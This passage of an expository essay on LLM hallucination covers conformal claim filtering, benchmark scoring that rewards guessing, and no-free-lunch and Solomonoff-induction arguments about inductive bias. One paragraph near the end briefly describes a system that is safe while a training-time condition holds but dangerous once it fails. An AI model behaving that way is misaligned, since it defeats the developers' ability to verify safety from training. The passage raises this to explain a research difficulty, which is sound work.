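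Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three collections and checked GPT-4's claims themselves. They repeatedly split the questions at random, using half for calibration and half for testing. For short biographies, only about 25% of GPT-4's original answers were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, filtering improved the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar improvement by removing a tenth. The results matched the targets closely on average, but they varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points because there were so few calibration questions.

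Users lose detail when a biography is filtered. GPT-4's original text about Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. The filtered version kept only the statements that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia, was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

Filtering can also damage an argument even when every remaining claim is true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that the guarantee requires only that each remaining claim follow from the truth. A step in a mathematical solution can meet this condition and still make no sense if the filter has removed the step before it.

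### How much of the answer survives

Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the threshold may be so high that the answers become uninformative or empty. The strongest recent results on this problem come from *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses much larger collections to compare its own method with Mohri and Hashimoto's and with one by Cherian and colleagues, which lets the threshold depend on features of the question and answer.

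The table gives the share of claims that each method kept. The target is the share of answers that should contain no false claims, and every method came within two percentage points of it.

| Questions | Target | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical | 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
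| Biographies | 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies | 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies | 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

All three methods have essentially the same guarantee, yet at the 90% target for medical questions, one keeps 25 times as many claims as another. The original method also kept far less on these questions than in Mohri and Hashimoto's test on biographies. How much of a model's output a method keeps therefore depends on the scores and the data, which the guarantee does not cover.

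Noh and colleagues think the original method loses so much because each answer's threshold depends on a single claim, the false one with the highest score. One badly overrated falsehood can make the threshold much stricter. Their method instead estimates the chance that all the remaining claims are true together. Three language models rate the probability that each claim is true, and the method combines their ratings. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities one at a time. If they are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.9, the method keeps the first three claims. (It also makes a random choice about the next claim so as not to be too cautious.)

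The method sets the threshold from calibration examples instead of using the target itself, because the ratings may be wrong and the claims may depend on each other. The guarantee still follows from the argument about ranks. Better ratings let the method keep more claims, but the guarantee doesn't require them.

A high share of correct answers can also include many empty ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that the usual measure counts an empty answer as correct. Suppose 10% of all answers contain a false claim and 80% are empty. All the false claims are then in the remaining 20%, so half of the non-empty answers contain one. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it covers all questions together, not only those the model answers.

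Chen and colleagues tested filtering on models that received the relevant source text with the question. Even then, strict targets produced many empty answers. Larger language models were not consistently better at scoring claims. Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Averages and individual questions

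The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Barber and colleagues note that a doctor's ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Noh and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with the original filter. With a target of 80%, 84% of medical answers in the group at lowest risk of containing a false claim had none, compared with 73% in the group at highest risk.

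A guarantee for each individual input would be better. Vovk, building on work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide one for every distribution when each input has probability zero, as with exact body temperatures. For any temperature and any possible answer, we can change the distribution so that the answer is correct for everyone within a tiny interval around that temperature. If the interval is small enough, the training data almost certainly contain nobody from it, so the method can't detect the change.

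The method must include the chosen answer with probability at least 1 − α under the changed distribution, so it must do so under the original distribution too. The same is true of every other answer, so with 365 possible answers and α = 10%, the method must return at least 328 of them on average. If the answer can be any number, Barber and colleagues state that the range must have infinite expected length.

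This result doesn't strictly apply to text, because there are only countably many strings, so almost every question users send has a positive probability. Vovk notes that such inputs are an exception, because the method can calibrate on earlier examples with the same input. But a 10% target requires at least nine such examples. For a question that makes up one in a billion of all questions, that means about nine billion calibration examples, and until then the method can only abstain. The abstaining memorizer needs just one earlier copy of each question, but only because its data are clean.

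Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, an error rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method can meet this guarantee by erring on at most 0.5% of all patients, since even if all the errors fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it. This makes the ranges very wide, and they proved that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must cover every possible group of that size.

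Useful guarantees are possible for groups chosen in advance. The simplest method, which Vovk describes, is to calibrate separately for each group. Noh and colleagues used this method for medical answers. With the 80% target, the answers were free of false claims 79% to 80% of the time in all three risk groups. This requires more checking, because 100 groups with 99 calibration questions each need 9,900 questions. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give bounds that depend on the VC dimension of the class of groups.

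Other methods don't need separate groups. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that varies with features of the input, and reports more reliable results for subgroups. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes one that requires the success rate to match its target on average when some inputs are given more weight than others. Both methods reduce the differences in reliability between inputs but can't provide the full guarantee for each one.

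### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails if users start to ask different kinds of questions after calibration. As with the memorizer, the damage is limited if no question becomes much more common, but a developer seldom knows how large the increase could be.

Noh and colleagues tested such a change by calibrating on easier medical questions and testing on harder ones. With a target of 80%, only 65% to 77% of the answers were free of false claims, depending on the risk group. They then estimated which kinds of questions had become more common and resampled the calibration examples to match, which raised the share to between 75% and 84%. The correction requires a sample of the new questions, but not their answers.

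Changing the model, like changing the questions, can push the share of answers without false claims below the target. Chen and colleagues found this, especially on mathematics problems, when they set a threshold using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

They also replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, which made the share fall sharply. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration data restored the share, but it made the threshold so strict that many more answers were empty. The scoring methods couldn't distinguish the new falsehoods from true claims, so the filter could remove them only by removing many true claims too.

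### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Even a model that could abstain reliably might look worse in comparisons. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on the full SimpleQA test, using a simple rule under which a model replies "I don't know" if two of its answers to the same question disagree. The rule reduced errors but also accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. The experiment compares different instructions about abstaining, according to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the guide to the published code.

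Two random guesses at a birthday agree only once in 365 attempts, so the rule removes nearly all such guesses. But it also removes correct answers. If a model gives the right date 60% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, its accuracy falls to 36%, because that is how often two of its answers are both right. The rule can't remove an error the model repeats every time, such as a date it learned wrongly.

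Most tests give points only for right answers, so a model gains nothing by replacing a wrong answer with an abstention. If it has a probability p of being right, it can expect p points from guessing and none from abstaining. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has graders rate answers on a scale, but its instructions may still favour an answer with some hallucinations over an abstention. Search tools don't change this incentive, because a model that finds nothing still gains by guessing.

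Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% therefore corresponds to a penalty of one point, 75% to three points and 90% to nine. (The 2025 paper gives two points for 75%, but its own formula gives three.) Some examinations for people work in a similar way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

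The table applies two of these penalties to the SimpleQA results in the *Nature* article, with scores per 100 questions.

| Model | Accuracy only | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | −13 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | −83 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | −92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | −53 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude ranks last of the four models by accuracy but second with either penalty, because it abstains much more often than the others. With a penalty of three points, all four do worse than a model that never answers. They might do better if they were given the penalty, since they could then abstain on more questions.

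This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model wins under a high penalty and a bold one under a low penalty, so the ranking depends on a choice that the models can't adjust to. With the threshold stated, a single model can be the best at every threshold by changing how often it answers. They also want established tests to adopt such penalties, because developers may ignore a separate hallucination test if guessing still raises a model's scores on all the others.

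Penalties change what a model gains from abstaining, but the model must still estimate its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioral calibration" for the ability to answer only when this chance exceeds the stated threshold. Testers can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without having the model output a probability. For example, if a model is right only 60% of the time when it answers under a 75% threshold, it is answering too often.

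## Which assumptions let real learners succeed

People and machines learn many things from a tiny fraction of the possible examples. A child who has practised a few hundred sums can do most others. The no-free-lunch theorem is consistent with this because every procedure does well on some ground truths. But it implies that success depends on something besides the data. Researchers disagree about what that is and whether anyone can justify relying on it.

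### Two small classes that fit the same data

The earlier example from Ebtekar and colleagues, with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, illustrates the problem. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit the three observations, but they give different values at 0.

Learning theory seems to favour the first rule because it belongs to a small class. With arithmetic that wraps round at 19, there are only 361 straight-line rules, of the form ax + b. Three random answers would fit one of them only once in 19 times, so a good fit is some evidence. There are 130,321 rules with powers up to x³, and any three answers will fit some of them, so a good fit to that class is no evidence.

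However, the second rule also belongs to a class of 361 rules, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Ebtekar and colleagues constructed this class from the second rule, but a developer who had chosen it before seeing the data would have had the same guarantee as one who chose straight lines. The straight-line class does well if the first rule is true and badly if the second is, and the reverse holds for the other class. The size of a class, like its VC dimension, therefore doesn't indicate which class to choose.

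Preferring low powers of x is not enough either. Rounding a number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, but straight lines fit it badly.

### Learning a bias from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch theorem still applies when a learner relies on the past success of straight lines. Suppose a learner has already faced a thousand problems of this kind and has seen the whole function each time. The numbered list of problems is itself a function from each problem's number to its correct rule, so predicting the next rule is another learning problem to which the theorem also applies. Even if all thousand rules were straight lines, no more lists would continue with f(x) = x than with any particular irregular rule.

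Evolution doesn't avoid the obstacle either. In a toy model from the same paper, each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function. Each day a number arrives, and only the creatures that give the right answer survive. Suppose the right function is f(x) = x and the numbers on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If all functions were equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 gives the right answer when 0 arrives on the fourth day, the same share as without any selection.

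The survivors would do better if some functions had been more common in the original population. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution started this way, because molecules can form simple computing machines, which makes functions that simple circuits can compute more common.

Their argument is about where a learner's first bias comes from. Experience can refine an existing bias, but it can't be the only justification for one, because learning from experience already requires a bias.

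### Weighting every program

Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general bias in 1964. His method, Solomonoff induction, predicts a sequence of bits by combining the forecasts of all computer programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that after a long run of 1s, for example, the method gives a high probability to another 1. A program that prints 1s forever is very short, while one that switches to 0 after exactly 7,341 of them is longer because it has to contain that number.

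The method's guarantee uses the logarithmic loss. A forecaster that gives a probability of 1/8 to what happens loses log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If we combine many forecasters, with weights that add up to at most 1, the combined forecast gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a forecaster with weight w gives it. Its total loss is therefore at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than that forecaster's. For a weight of 1/1,024, the difference is at most ten bits, however long the sequence.

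Ebtekar and colleagues add the predictor's background information, q, which might include stored files and the whole of the Web. They call this its information vantage point. Let Mᵍ(x), with g standing for access to q, be the probability that a computer with this access prints a sequence starting with x when coin flips determine its program. Short programs come up more often, so they have more weight. Let μₚ be a rival predictor with code p, and let L be the total loss. Then

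L(Mᵍ, x) − L(μₚ, x) ≤ I(p : x | q) + c.

The term I(p : x | q) is how many bits lower the method's loss on x would be if it had access to p as well as q. The constant c depends only on the choice of reference computer. A rival can therefore do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the background information lacks.

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions whose answers came from coin flips. A rival with the answers stored in its code loses nothing, while the method loses about 100 bits. The bound permits this because the stored answers are 100 bits of information about the test. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program can't be expected to produce such code from the background information and random bits, so someone would have to obtain the answers to build the rival.

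The bound guarantees only that no predictor people could realistically build would have done much better. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the predictions can still be inaccurate.

The bound also doesn't apply directly to hallucination, because it covers only the logarithmic loss, while the hallucination probability counts errors. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence on which the method gets every bit wrong, although one of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time. They think such a sequence is unlikely to occur naturally, since constructing it requires the method's own predictions, which no computer can calculate.

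When the data follow a simple rule, the bound limits the number of errors. If a program of K bits prints the whole sequence, the method's total loss is at most about K bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to that loss, because the method gave the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less. The method therefore makes at most about K wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends.

### Why no computer can run the method

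Solomonoff induction must account for programs that run forever without printing another bit. Identifying all such programs would solve the halting problem, so no computer can carry out the method exactly.

Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument from 1963 shows that no computable predictor can keep its total loss within a fixed amount of every other computable predictor's. For any computable predictor, a second program can run it at each step and then print a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor then has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while another predictor that uses the second program predicts the sequence perfectly, so the difference between their total losses grows without limit.

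A developer can still approximate the method, for instance by limiting how long each program runs. But Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that any such approximation loses the method's main advantage, which is that it eventually succeeds on every computable pattern. He adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer and time limit. So the claim that AI systems approximate Solomonoff induction is informative only if it specifies the computer and how close the approximation is.

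Ebtekar and colleagues call their evidence for this claim preliminary. For networks before training, they cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide neural network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Choosing parameters at random until the network fits the data therefore tends to produce one of these simpler functions. Narrow networks are related to short programs but are not equivalent to them.

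Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a network to predict data generated by random programs, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff induction on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain this, because by the no-free-lunch theorem the data don't determine the answers on unseen inputs. Some of the network's bias must come from its design or the way it was trained. It is still unknown whether that bias favours short programs in general.

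### The choice of description language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a one-word command for the second rule in the example, that rule would be simpler than f(x) = x.

*Realism about the external world* gives the traditional answer, that the choice of universal computer changes the probabilities only by constant factors. This is because one computer can run another's programs through an interpreter whose length doesn't depend on the data. Yet *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that researchers describe the method as highly dependent on this choice. Both descriptions are correct, because the constant matters less as a sequence grows but can decide the prediction on a short one. A 1,000-bit interpreter can change the relative weights of two rules by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which three observations can't offset.

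Ebtekar and colleagues reply by replacing simplicity with accessibility, which depends on what the predictor already has. A compressed file of *Hamlet* is shorter than the full text, but someone with internet access needs only a brief command to download the play, and someone who has memorized it needs only the title. Similarly, if the background information includes all the programming languages people use, a short program can call any of them, but not a language built around the second rule, because nobody has made one.

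This also distinguishes the two rules in the example. It is easy to write a program that chooses f(x) = x after the first observation. A program that chose the second rule that early would need to contain information equivalent to all three observations.

The reply deals well with contrived languages, but it makes the best prediction depend on who is predicting. It also gives no reason to expect the world to follow accessible rules. Sterkenburg would add that it offers developers little practical help, because they must choose among computable methods and the guarantee applies to an uncomputable one. He recommends studying the particular bias of each learning procedure and asking what data it suits.

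### A preference that data and networks share

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give a more empirical answer in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, arguing that real data mostly have low complexity and that neural networks are biased toward such data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Nearly all strings are about as complex as their length allows. Fewer than one bit string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. If all ground truths are equally likely, the labels will therefore almost certainly have no pattern to learn.

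Real labels can often be compressed a lot, which is almost never true of random labels. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several image collections and tables of data. For most of the tables, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than a direct list of the labels.

They then tested whether a network's bias is useful outside the field it was designed for. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in pictures, still learned to classify the rows well, although neighbouring pixels had no special relationship. A bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of this performance.

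To test language models, researchers generated number sequences from formulas containing addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They gave sequences of 30 numerical tokens to several versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The probability that the models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller ones.

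GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple sequences from human text, so researchers also tested untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. These models generated sequences of ten binary symbols. A uniform choice would produce all 1,024 possible sequences equally often, but the untrained models were exponentially more likely to produce sequences that repeat a short block. A second test compared 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols from each source. Both trained and untrained models produced simpler sequences on average than a uniform choice.

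These experiments show that untrained networks already have a bias that suits many kinds of data. But repeating a short block is a very limited kind of simplicity, and a bias toward it is very different from a bias toward true statements.

Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the idea that every problem needs an expert to choose a suitable model. Suppose a developer tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the one with the lowest error. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, with 99% confidence, its true error is at most 3.4 percentage points above its measured error. (Their formula actually gives 2.4 points.) The bound doesn't guarantee that any of the models is good.

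Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute the shared preference, but they ask what the complexity is relative to. They also object that an argument from past success assumes that future problems will resemble past ones. This makes the argument circular if it is meant to justify induction. The objection doesn't apply if the argument is only meant to explain why networks have worked so far, because that explanation relies only on facts about existing data.

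### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to look for one assumption that justifies all learning. They distinguish procedures that take only data from those that also take a model, such as a class of possible rules. Empirical risk minimization is of the second kind because it needs a class to choose from. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that the method combined with a particular class fails on some ground truths. The method itself is still justified because, given any class that isn't too large, it does nearly as well as the best rule in that class.

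A similar guarantee holds for a simple form of cross-validation. If a developer trains k procedures on half of n examples and uses the other half to choose between them, the expected error of the chosen procedure exceeds that of the best one by at most √(ln k / n). For 1,000 procedures and 10,000 examples, the difference is at most 2.6 percentage points, whatever the distribution.

An argument about the order of quantifiers supports Sterkenburg and Grünwald's view. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that all learning from experience assumes that nature is uniform, and that only experience could support this assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Elliott Sober's reply that Hume confused two claims. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that every inference needs the same one. For example, predicting tomorrow's temperature and predicting the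 next word in a sentence can rely on quite different facts about the world.

These local assumptions also need support, which usually comes from earlier inferences with their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this may lead to an endless regress, and they conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems leave Hume's problem of induction unchanged. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly states that methods can be justified relative to a model, but no model is justified absolutely.

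This position works best when a developer deliberately chooses a small class of rules, and it is harder to apply to language models. A large neural network can represent an enormous range of functions, and which one it learns depends partly on the training method, so it is unclear which model the justification is relative to. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that the separation between method and model is much more contentious in deep learning.

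### From no free lunch to inevitable hallucination

In his 2025 paper on the open world, Bowen Xu uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that hallucination is inevitable. He distinguishes contradictions of facts in the training data, which developers can in principle correct, from wrong generalizations to cases outside the data. He argues that without an assumption about future cases, nobody can say that one way of generalizing is better than another. In an open world, where the future need not resemble the past, no such assumption is safe, so he concludes that wrong generalizations will always occur.

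The theorem supports this conclusion only if no possible world has been ruled out. If all continuations of the data are equally likely, every model will make errors on unseen inputs. The textbook version doesn't assume equal likelihoods, but it shows only that each procedure fails in some world, which may not be ours.

Xu doesn't accept the premise. He says the environment is not wholly unstable, since no agent could adapt to one that was, and gives basic arithmetic as a case where models can extend what they have learned. Once he excludes some worlds, the theorem no longer settles whether training can make hallucinations negligible. How often a model errs then depends on which worlds remain and how well its bias suits them.

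Xu also argues that a second model trained to detect hallucinations would not solve the problem, because it too must generalize to new cases. That is true, but an imperfect detector can still be useful, and conformal methods can control how often errors get through as long as the distribution of questions doesn't change. Xu rejects abstention as well, because a machine that knows that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. But a model could answer that question and still reply "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday.

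His argument is strongest for situations that the training data don't cover at all. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI safety. If some condition holds throughout training but not once the system is in use, safe training answers fit two rules equally well, one that is always safe and one that is safe while the condition holds but dangerous once it fails. Developers therefore have to rely on the system's bias or add examples in which the condition fails.

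### Rules and arbitrary facts

Arithmetic shows how much a suitable bias can achieve. There are ten billion ways to add two whole numbers below 100,000. Suppose a program of 100 characters, or 800 bits, can do all these sums. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ programs of that length or less, so the earlier bound for a finite class of rules applies. If a procedure returns the shortest program that fits its examples, about 56,000 random sums are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. (To make this computable, the procedure can limit each program's running time.)

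Those examples cover less than 0.001% of the possible sums, so the unseen mass is above 99.999%. The memorizing procedure would get nearly every new sum wrong, but a large unseen mass doesn't imply a high hallucination probability in arithmetic.

Now suppose the ten billion questions ask for the birthdays of ten billion people. If the dates are random, the shortest program that answers them all is essentially a list. Each date takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so the list takes about 85 billion bits. The same bound then requires 5.9 trillion examples, or 590 per person, while the memorizer needs only about 46 billion to reduce its average error to 1%. A preference for short programs doesn't help, because the programs that fit the known birthdays and get the unknown ones right are all long, and for any particular set of wrong answers to the unknown ones, just as many programs fit the known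 birthdays and give those answers instead.

Ebtekar and colleagues draw the same contrast between the digits of π and a random string. After seeing a few digits of π, a learner can find a short program that prints the rest, but it can learn a random string only by observing all of it.

Grammar lies between these extremes. A learner who knows that English nouns usually add "-s" can form the plural of a noun invented yesterday. But the rule gives "childs" for "child", so the learner has to see "children" at least once. English has few irregular forms, and the common ones appear in text so often that a model's training data probably includes them.

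A theorem by Goldblum and colleagues shows that a model needs a long description to store arbitrary facts. If the labels are random, no model with a short description can predict them much better than chance, even the labels it trained on. With a billion random birthdays, for example, a model that takes a billion bits to describe can reduce the average loss from 8.5 bits to about 7.5 at best, which is the loss from giving each correct date a probability of 2/365 instead of 1/365.

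A good general bias can still help with unseen facts by showing that the model doesn't know them. A program that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is very short, so Solomonoff induction can't do much worse than this program under the logarithmic loss. If birthdays are random, no predictor can expect to do better than the program either. Solomonoff induction's forecasts for people it has never seen must therefore approach 1/365 for each date. If it had to name a date, it would still be wrong 99.7% of the time, but its probabilities would show that it should abstain.
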